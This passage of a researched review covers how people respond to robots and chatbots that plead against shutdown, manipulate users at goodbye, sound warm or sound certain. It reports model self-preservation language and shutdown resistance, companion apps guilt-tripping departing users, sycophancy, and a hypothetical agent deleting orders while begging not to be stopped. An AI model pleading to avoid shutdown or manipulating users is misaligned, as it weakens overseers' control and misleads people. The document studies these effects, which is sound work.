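The plea clearly delayed people only when their earlier conversation with the robot had been functional. Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to find the sociable robot harder to switch off. They suggest that the emotional outburst contradicted people's impression of the functional robot, so people needed time to make sense of it.

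Judging by the averages, only 14 people had a functional conversation, heard the plea and then switched the robot off. Their waits varied so much that a few very long ones may account for most of the delay. Long waits don't necessarily show sympathy either. The plea delayed people who were keen on technology but not those who were less keen, and the researchers think the enthusiasts may have wanted to see what the robot would do next. The style of conversation made no detectable difference to how many people left the robot on.

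The 14 people who left the robot on, including the one whose robot stayed silent, could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the interaction would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection.

### Permission to leave it on

The loudspeaker message allowed participants to leave the robot on. Participants rated whether it had sounded like a request or a free choice, and their answers averaged near the middle of the scale but varied widely. Some people may therefore have taken the plea as permission to leave the robot on, or as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to. Others may have wondered whether switching it off would interrupt the saving of the data. The optional wording can't explain the result by itself, because people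 whose robot didn't plead heard the same message and all but one switched it off. But the plea may have reminded people of an option they would otherwise have ignored.

*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) used a firmer instruction. The researchers told 106 Hungarian students before the task that they must turn Nao off at the end. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) did not turn it off. This suggests that people don't need permission to give in to a plea, but the study had no group with a silent robot for comparison. The 35 may also include students who only told the experimenter that they did not know what to do.

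Some of these students had supervised the robot during the task, others had worked with it as equals, and a third group had only talked to it. About the same share of each group left it on. Students who felt more tension over the request were more likely to leave the robot on.

An older experiment had a very different result. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played a code-breaking game with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. They knew from the start that they would have to switch it off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When they were told to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off.

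Participants took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch the robot off if it had been intelligent and agreeable during the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. The groups were small, with eight people in the first and 11 in the second. Because the robot begged in both, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of begging. The result also conflicts with the later finding on sociable robots, since people here hesitated longer over the agreeable robot.

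It isn't clear why a third of the Hungarian students left Nao on when nobody in the 2007 experiment left iCat on. Both groups had clear instructions, and the supposed consequences of being switched off were worse for iCat. One difference is that Nao claimed to be afraid, while iCat asked in disbelief whether the participant was really going to switch it off. The robots also looked different, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

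A robot can affect people without using words. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had seemed to watch them sort screws. For half of the students, the arm's motors cut out at once, and 17 of those 20 described the movement in terms such as "dying". For the other 20, the arm slowly folded up first, and only three described the movement negatively. The study did not measure willingness to switch the arm off. A gentler shutdown might make people less reluctant to stop a robot, but the students rated the arm that folded up as more lifelike and intelligent, and Bartneck and colleagues found that people hesitated longer before switching off an intelligent robot.

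Horstmann and colleagues assigned the plea at random, so the 28-percentage-point increase in people who left Nao on is a distortion, even if compassion for an apparently frightened robot is understandable. However, leaving Nao on had no bad consequences. People might ignore the same words from a machine that was damaging something they cared about, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Pleas from language models

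No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond when a language-model agent pleads or protests as they end, reset or replace it. Li and colleagues came fairly close with a chatbot that expressed sorrow to participants over its labelling errors, but they did not ask participants to switch it off.

Researchers have mostly studied how the models behave. *SurvAIval* (2026) presents 142 test scenarios in which an agent with software tools must make a decision about itself, such as one affecting its survival. It notes that clearer instructions at best partly reduce self-preservation. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models. It attributes this language to the human writing that models are trained on, which is full of pleading and fear of death.

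A model might also resist shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes this explanation, which requires no self-awareness. A plea might then be a useful warning that the agent is putting its task ahead of the user's instructions, but it would not be evidence of fear. Someone who took the plea as a warning would have more reason to switch the agent off.

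### Emotional appeals at goodbye

The closest experiments with language models concern users leaving a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. A language model played the user, chatting briefly with the app's character before saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) were attempts to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this in 200 conversations, so the behavior is evidently avoidable.

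The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion that ran on GPT-4. Participants said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time in seconds | Average number of extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.6 |
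| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| It exists only for the user, and "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

The reply most like Nao's plea kept people 26 seconds longer than a friendly goodbye did, but it was the least effective of the five. The most effective reply expressed hardly any emotion and made people curious. Guilt did not explain, in any group, why people stayed.

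In a sample of the conversations that continued after the plea, 54% of the participants responded politely and 21% objected. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Across all five manipulative replies, three quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. In a later experiment, needy and coercive replies did the most to make people see the app as manipulative and want to stop using it.

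A friendly goodbye ends a conversation, while each of the other replies leaves something to answer, so some of the extra time may have had nothing to do with emotion. Comparing them with an unemotional reply that also left the conversation open would have shown how much the neediness added. Leaving an app also differs from shutting a system down, because the user can come back to the same companion the next day. The results still suggest that an appeal can hold people's attention for a while without changing their decision to leave.

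### Grief over a changed companion

People who have used an AI companion for months may respond more strongly than someone who met Jessie 15 minutes earlier. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about two chatbots. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after a major update to each chatbot.

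In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The share of negative posts on the Replika forum rose from 13% to 38%. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which reportedly made the chatbot colder and less sycophantic. The share of negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Expressions of sadness and anger about loss also increased. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

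People who post on these forums are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, and the researchers counted words but did not assess anyone's health. The grief matters for oversight because both updates addressed what others saw as faults. If correcting a fault feels to users like losing a friend, a company will face pressure to leave it alone.

OpenAI soon faced such pressure when it introduced GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, an older model known for its warmth. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, including one from a user who never got the chance to say goodbye to "Hugh". In 13%, users described how much their work depended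 on the model, and some posts did both.

Many users also objected to losing the choice. Of the 31 posts that used the most coercive terms for the change, such as "forced", about half (16) included demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, but a larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), also found protest about issues other than companionship. Of its 57,419 posts, 11% concerned collective action and 10% concerned user rights and the governance of AI. OpenAI's reversal can't be attributed to grief alone, because customers were also complaining about losing a tool they had paid for.

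These studies record users pleading on a model's behalf, but they do not show that GPT-4o asked anyone to save it. Users had grown attached to it over months of use, and a model may not need to plead if its users will do so for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

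Companies could make such changes easier to accept. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users' reactions depended partly on how final the loss seemed, and reported that no platform had designed a way for users' relationships with chatbots to end.

### How much weight a plea deserves

Suppose the shop owner catches her agent while it is still deleting orders. As she moves to stop it, it writes that it is frightened and begs her to wait. If the plea only imitates human writing, she loses more orders while she reconsiders and gains nothing. A company that wanted its agents to stay in use could even train them to plead, and people would then hesitate most to switch off the agents that pleaded most persuasively.

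Some philosophers and AI developers think such expressions still deserve some weight. Nobody can yet rule out that an AI system has experiences that matter morally, and ignoring real distress could be a serious wrong. Precautions that take little effort may therefore be worthwhile even if such experiences are unlikely. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in 2025 that it would preserve the parameters of its publicly released models after retiring them, partly because of this uncertainty.

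But uncertainty about whether a system can suffer doesn't make its plea good evidence that it does. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has feelings. An agent with feelings would plead in half of all shutdowns, and one without them would plead in 45%, because it learned from human writing. Then a plea raises the probability of feelings only slightly:

P(feelings | plea) = (0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.45) ≈ 0.011

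If the agent says nothing, the probability is still about 0.9%. Anyone who would take precautions for an agent that pleads should therefore take nearly the same precautions for one that stays silent. People in the 2018 experiment instead spared the robot far more often when it pleaded than when it stayed silent. A different estimate of how closely a model's words follow its internal states would change the calculation.

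Pausing an agent creates less conflict between concern for the agent and concern for oversight than permanently deleting it does. If the shop owner can stop her agent immediately and keep a saved copy, she can protect her remaining orders and consider its plea afterwards.

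## Chatbots trained to sound warm

A chatbot can sound warm in every reply, whereas a plea or an apology comes at a particular moment. Warmth is how much a system's manner leads people to infer friendly intent. Many companies want their chatbots to be warm. OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and companion apps such as Replika offer friendship and romance.

A warm manner could lead people to trust a chatbot's answers more than they should. Training a model to sound warm could also make its answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the second possibility in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Their experiment measured what models wrote, not how people responded.

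Training a chatbot to sound warm may also make it more sycophantic, so that it affirms what users believe or want even when they are wrong. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, and language models learn from human writing. If warm language in that writing tends to go with agreement, a model that learns to write warmly may also learn to avoid contradicting people.

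### Five models and their warmer versions

The researchers selected 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 donated by ChatGPT users, balancing uses such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in these conversations in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy. As a check, they compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals.

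They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewrites: GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's parameters to make it more likely to write replies like the examples. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned versions sounded warmer than the originals.

Each model and its warm version answered 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation, and 500 questions from each of three other sets. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human grades.

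| Question set | What it tests | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

Overall, warm models were 7.43 percentage points more likely to answer incorrectly, after adjusting for the model and the question set. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so where the rate was lowest, a rise of this size more than doubles the number of errors. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, which has the same title, gives an example. Most models will answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes bring relief.

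### Sad users and false beliefs

The researchers also added a personal statement to each question, in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model, or said how much depended on the answer. In half of the tests, the user also suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
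|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Out of 1,000 questions from sad users, a warm model would on average get about 119 more wrong than the original model. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no clear difference, so the problem is not a general weakness with emotional users.

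Suppose the shop owner tells a chatbot that she has had a miserable month and thinks a second copy of her orders on the same server will protect them if the server fails. She is wrong, but a model trained to sound warm is more likely than the original model to agree with her.

The 11-point gap for false beliefs overstates how much warmth adds to sycophancy, because warm models also make more mistakes when the user suggests no answer. In the researchers' analysis of false beliefs, the gap without a suggested answer was 6.8 points, so only about four of the 11 points come from the warm models' greater readiness to go along with the user.

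All of these averages look modest beside the figure in the abstract, which is that error rates were 10 to 30 points higher in warm models. The article does not specify which comparisons that range covers. The study tested five models on four sets of questions with 18 kinds of message, which makes 360 combinations. An average of 7 or 12 points can include some combinations with gaps of 20 or 30, so the range probably describes the worse combinations. For a typical question the better estimate is about 7 points, or 12 if the user is sad. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gave the same range, but its title was stronger than that of the *Nature* version, which replaced "makes" with "can".

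### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its tone, so the researchers looked for other explanations for the errors. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Most of the models had evidently kept their abilities, and a developer who ran only these tests would have missed the problem. Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the error gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

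The most informative check used cold versions of three of the models. The researchers fine-tuned them on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The difference between the cold and warm models was statistically significant in 79% of the test conditions.

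This is good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the errors. The comparison is less well controlled for GPT-4o, because cold training was unstable and the researchers had to make smaller adjustments at each step than for the warm version. The cold replies were more direct as well as less friendly, and directness may help a model commit to the right answer.

Fine-tuning a model on the original replies, with no change of tone, would have helped separate these effects. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports controls that used the same data, and attributes much of the lost accuracy to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and what a model has learned to handle. For example, a model trained to imitate another chatbot's replies may pick up some of the other chatbot's mistakes, whatever the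 tone.

This account doesn't easily explain the cold models, which learned from the same conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. Perhaps the conversations reduced the accuracy of both versions, but the direct style made up for it in the cold ones. Part of the gap between warm and cold models would then come from directness improving accuracy rather than warmth reducing it.

Other ways of making a model warmer also made it less accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm, accuracy fell by less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning, though Qwen-32b still lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the replies that developers want, made models more empathetic but weakened their recall of facts and their honesty about beliefs. Adapting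 the tone to the task improved honesty and reduced sycophancy more than training directly for warmth did, but training for warmth increased empathy more consistently. The trade-off seems real, but its size depends on the method, so the 7-point figure does not apply to every warm chatbot.

### Tests on newer models

The 2024 models are now well behind the best available. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. Of its 500 conversations, 390 test for sycophancy, and the other 110 test whether a model gives users the validation their situation warrants.

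The newer models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of the eight withheld warranted validation in at most 5.5% of the relevant conversations. Instructing the models to prioritise accuracy made all of them less sycophantic, but it also made seven significantly more likely to withhold validation. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased such failures in two.

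Sycophancy therefore persists in models newer than those in the *Nature* study. *FIGS* does not show that warmth causes it, because nobody made the eight models warmer for the test. But the side effect of the accuracy instruction suggests that tone and accuracy are still linked in newer models, so a developer who asks for more of one may get less of the other.

### How much warmth adds to trust

A wrong answer does little harm if nobody believes it, so warmth's effect on people matters as much as its effect on models. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on people in more than 2,000 short interactions between a chatbot and 115 participants, mostly young adults in the Los Angeles area. Each person discussed one topic, such as biology or relationship advice, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales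 after every two exchanges.

For about half of the participants, instructions to the chatbot set its warmth and its competence at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the others, the instructions varied cognitive empathy, which means recognising what another person is thinking or feeling, and affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling.

| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in perceived human-likeness |
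|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | Not detectable |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | Not detectable | +0.49 |

Warmth added about a quarter as much trust as competence did. That ratio depends on how incompetent the least competent chatbot was. If it had been more competent, competence would have seemed less important. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so a company would gain little trust by making a friendly chatbot even warmer.

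Warmth also raised participants' trust about as much when the chatbot was incompetent as when it was competent. If the friendly tone didn't change the quality of the answers, this extra trust was unwarranted. If it made the answers worse, as it sometimes did in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, trust rose as accuracy fell. Suppose an ordinary model is wrong on 20% of questions and its warm version on 27%. Someone who notices the friendly tone should then lower their confidence in an answer from 80% to 73%.

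Participants found the chatbot more human, but no more trustworthy, when it appeared to share someone's feelings. They trusted it more when it appeared to understand those feelings (cognitive empathy), and some of that trust may have been justified. They also rated it 0.87 points more useful when it showed the most cognitive empathy, perhaps because a chatbot that understands someone's problem gives advice that fits it better.

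This experiment collected ratings of trust but did not measure reliance. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance in their study of advice about countries' populations, and found that people who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT took its advice slightly less often. They suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased when the question is factual, and that feelings might matter more in advice about relationships or mental health.

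The advice in that study actually came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the new participants' own first answers (62.7%). When the advice contradicted their answers, the new participants switched 58% of the time and ended up no more accurate. Seeing intelligence in the chatbot was therefore associated with relying on it more than its accuracy justified, but seeing feeling in it was not.

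### Emotional content in visible "thinking"

Some chatbots show their "thinking" before they answer, and this text can express care as well as reasoning. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. For five seconds before the advice appeared, one group read that the chatbot intended to be empathetic and validating, another read that it would rely on expert knowledge and evidence, and a third saw no thinking.

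The emotional statement made the chatbot seem warmer than no statement did (4.71 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and more empathetic. On a 100-point measure of understanding and trust, only the chatbot that promised expertise scored significantly higher than the one with no statement (71.6 against 61.7). The chatbot with the emotional statement scored 65.4. Neither statement had a detectable effect on perceived competence or on people's wish to use the chatbot again.

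The same instructions produced the advice in all three groups, and the "thinking" came from a separate request to the model. The advice had not been checked against evidence, so the ten points the chatbot gained by promising expertise were a distortion. The emotional statement produced little distortion on average, though individual reactions varied widely. Some participants said the empathy made them more willing to listen. Others found it patronising or fake, and one was disappointed because the advice was less personal than the "thinking" had led them to expect.

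### Agreement and the willingness to apologise

Warmth is about how a chatbot speaks, but sycophancy also affects what it says. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, not just a factual claim. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user and flatters them at the same time.

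Cheng and colleagues compared the replies of 11 models with human judgments. One of the three question sets came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of the figures for the three question sets (48, 51 and 47), and a percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero.

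The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

In the live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, than people whose chatbot did not. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2.0 points on being right and 1.0 to 1.5 on repair. People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

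People nonetheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. They rated its capability and integrity 6 to 9% higher, and were 13% more willing to return to it. They often called it objective, fair or honest. The experimenters had decided at random whether it would agree, so its agreement was not evidence of these qualities or of who was right.

One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also varied the tone, making half of the replies warm and human-like and the other half neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Both depended instead on whether the reply took their side. Sycophantic replies do not need to sound friendly. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this behaviour "unconventional" and said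 that it seemed "to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

This result helps explain how warmth training could affect people's judgment. A friendly tone may do little by itself, but the training also changes the content, making a model more likely to agree. The connection is still indirect, because Ibrahim and colleagues mostly tested factual questions, Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, and no experiment has trained a model to be warm and then measured the effect on its users' decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues do report early evidence that warm models also approve too readily of what users have done when they ask for personal advice.

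The experiments by Cheng and colleagues included no neutral replies, because people tended to read them as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism that made people more humble.

In the other experiment with imagined conflicts, people who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who thought a human had written the same words, but the reply changed their judgment just as much. A warning label that lowers people's stated trust may therefore not reduce the effect of the flattery.

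Users' preference for agreement also gives companies a reason to supply it. If a company trains a model on users' ratings and they rate agreement highly, the model will learn to agree. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

### Empathy that seems fake

People do not always respond better to a chatbot that expresses empathy. Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, asked 355 people to imagine having chest pain that spread to their arms and to consult a chatbot about it. All four versions of the chatbot followed the same script and said the cause was most likely muscular tension, but three added a few sentences of empathy, sympathy or helpfulness.

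All three additions made the chatbot seem warmer, and all three made it seem less authentic. People who found it warmer trusted it more (0.36 points for each point of warmth), and so did people who found it more authentic (0.28 points for each point of authenticity). Multiplying these figures by the changes in each rating shows what happened to trust:

| What the chatbot added | Effect on trust through warmth | Effect on trust through authenticity | Sum |
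|---|---|---|---|
| "I can empathize well with your situation now" | 0.68 × 0.36 = +0.24 | −1.02 × 0.28 = −0.29 | −0.04 |
| "I feel sorry for you" | 0.71 × 0.36 = +0.26 | −0.90 × 0.28 = −0.25 | 0.00 |
| "I will give my best to help you" | 0.56 × 0.36 = +0.20 | −0.54 × 0.28 = −0.15 | +0.05 |

The two effects almost cancelled out, and none of the additions changed trust overall. Calibrated trust should stay the same here, because the medical content did. A company that asked users only about warmth would have judged all three versions successful. Seitz randomly assigned the wording, but not how warm or authentic people found it, so the links between those perceptions and trust are correlations.

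A second experiment with chatbots also found that empathy and sympathy reduced authenticity. A third found no such loss when participants believed they were dealing with a human. People seem to object to a claim that they think a machine cannot truthfully make. Offering help reduced authenticity less than claiming to empathise, perhaps because it implies less about the chatbot's inner life. Some participants in the earlier study of chatbot apologies similarly called empathic apologies fake or grovelling. In customer service, research published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2026 found that a chatbot's empathy can even worsen customers' reactions.

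These results seem to conflict with Kadambi and colleagues' finding that cognitive empathy increases trust, since Seitz's empathetic chatbots also used the line "I can well understand your concerns". Empathy may help when a chatbot gives evidence of understanding the user and backfire when it only claims to understand. Seitz's chatbot followed a fixed script, took many of its answers from buttons, and would have said the same to anyone. A language model can restate a person's specific problem and adapt its advice, which gives the person some evidence that it has processed what they wrote. No experiment has directly compared claimed and demonstrated empathy.

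### Warmth when the stakes are high

How much a caring manner matters may also depend on the stakes. For the University of Washington thesis *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su had 227 people read a chatbot's advice to a woman called Anna about a security alert or about wearing a mask. The chatbot was either precise or supportive, acknowledging her worries and asking about them. In the high-risk versions, Anna was an older woman whose passwords had leaked or whose city faced a new outbreak of disease. In the low-risk versions, she was a student in less danger.

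Participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot's competence and how much they felt they could confide in it and count on its care. They also rated how likely they would be to follow its advice if they were Anna. The table shows how much that likelihood rose, on a seven-point scale, with each extra point of trust.

| Kind of trust | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the chatbot's competence | 0.46 | 0.73 |
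| In its care | 0.29 | −0.06 (not significant) |

Trust in the chatbot's care was associated with following its advice only when little was at stake. The supportive style slightly increased that trust but had no detectable effect on people's willingness to follow the advice at either level of risk.

The manipulation was weak, because participants found the supportive chatbot only marginally more supportive than the precise one. The supportive replies were also much longer, and Anna's age changed along with the risk. Participants only imagined being Anna, so the study cannot show what they would do with their own accounts or health. The pattern is consistent with the experiments by Kadambi and colleagues and by Colombatto and colleagues, in which apparent ability mattered more than apparent feeling.

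Someone with chest pain may pay little attention to a chatbot's sympathy and look for signs that it knows medicine. This gives them only limited protection from a warm model that gives wrong answers. The warm models made their largest errors on medical questions, and a fluent wrong answer can look as competent as a right one.

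## Language models that sound sure

A chatbot can also seem competent because it sounds sure of itself. Listeners treat apparent confidence, like remorse, as evidence about the speaker. A person's certainty is some evidence that they are right, since people who say "it's definitely Tuesday" have usually checked or would at least be embarrassed to be wrong, but a language model can write the same words about a guess.

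Unlike remorse, confidence is easy to check. If a chatbot states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, about 900 of them should be right. A model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy is well calibrated.

Researchers call phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I think" epistemic markers. Those that signal certainty are strengtheners, and those that signal doubt are hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases:

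| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. Even with so few judgments, the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Certainty in five languages

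A strengthener, a phrase that expresses certainty, misleads people if the answer that follows is often wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often such answers are wrong by giving three 2024 models (GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1) 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

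Models seldom express certainty or doubt without prompting, so each prompt began with ten sample answers. Five expressed certainty, such as "I have no doubt that it is C", and five expressed doubt, such as "It might be B". Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. A majority vote sorted the phrases into weak (1–2), such as "It could be", moderate (3–5), such as "I believe it is", and strong (6–7), such as "It is definitely". The raters agreed only moderately, mostly because they disagreed about which phrases were moderate and which were strong. Classifiers trained on their ratings labelled the Llama models' phrases.

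When they used a strengthener, GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time, the larger Llama model 39% and the smaller one 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain than when it did not, so its strengtheners were weak evidence that an answer was right. The Llama models' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two cases.

How certain a model sounded depended partly on the language. Among GPT-4o's answers with a marker, 80% of those in Mandarin had a strengthener, compared with 42% in English, while 59% of those in Japanese had a hedge. These differences match the habits of human speakers but not the model's accuracy, which was lower in Mandarin (76%) than in English (81%). GPT-4o failed to produce a marker in most of its English and Mandarin answers, and the researchers excluded those, so the percentages for these languages describe a minority of its answers.

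### The risk of relying on a wrong answer

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", half in English and half in the other language. Below each question was only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", so participants had to judge the answer by this wording without seeing it. They chose either to use the AI's response or to look up the answer later.

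On average, people relied on replies with strengtheners 65% of the time. They relied even more often on plain replies such as "The answer is", perhaps because they expect a speaker with doubts to mention them. A model that never hedges therefore sounds sure even without strengtheners.

Rathi and colleagues combine the two rates into a measure they call overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = share of answers with a strengthener that are wrong × share of answers with a strengthener that people rely on

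With typical figures for GPT-4o, about 150 of every 1,000 answers in which the model sounds certain are wrong. People would rely on about 65% of those wrong answers, or 98, which is roughly 10% of the 1,000.

| Language | Reliance on strengtheners | GPT-4o: wrong with a strengthener | GPT-4o: risk | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong with a strengthener | Llama-3.1-8B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% | 38% | 25% |
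| French | 55% | 16% | 9% | 63% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% | 77% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% | 70% | 55% |

The average risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers can apply the measure to any model.

The risk is a projection, because no participant saw a wrong answer. It assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, but real users can read the answer and may recognise a mistake. Also, one of the two rates comes from exam questions and the other from geography trivia.

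A model's risk can be high because it gets many answers wrong, as well as because it sounds too sure. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 23% of the German questions correctly, about as many as guessing would, so most of its answers would have been wrong however they were phrased. The measure also leaves out how often a model uses strengtheners. GPT-4o used them in 42% of its marked English answers, and people would wrongly rely on 7% of those, or about 3% of all its marked English answers (0.42 × 0.07).

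Relying on an answer that is 85% likely to be right can be sensible if looking it up takes time. In every language tested, people relied more on answers with strengtheners (expressions of certainty), although even GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used them. This is a clearer sign that confident wording distorts people's judgment.

### A search engine that expresses doubt

If sounding sure increases reliance, expressing doubt should reduce it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong.

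For one group, the AI never expressed doubt. For another, half of its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers randomly chose which answers expressed doubt.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
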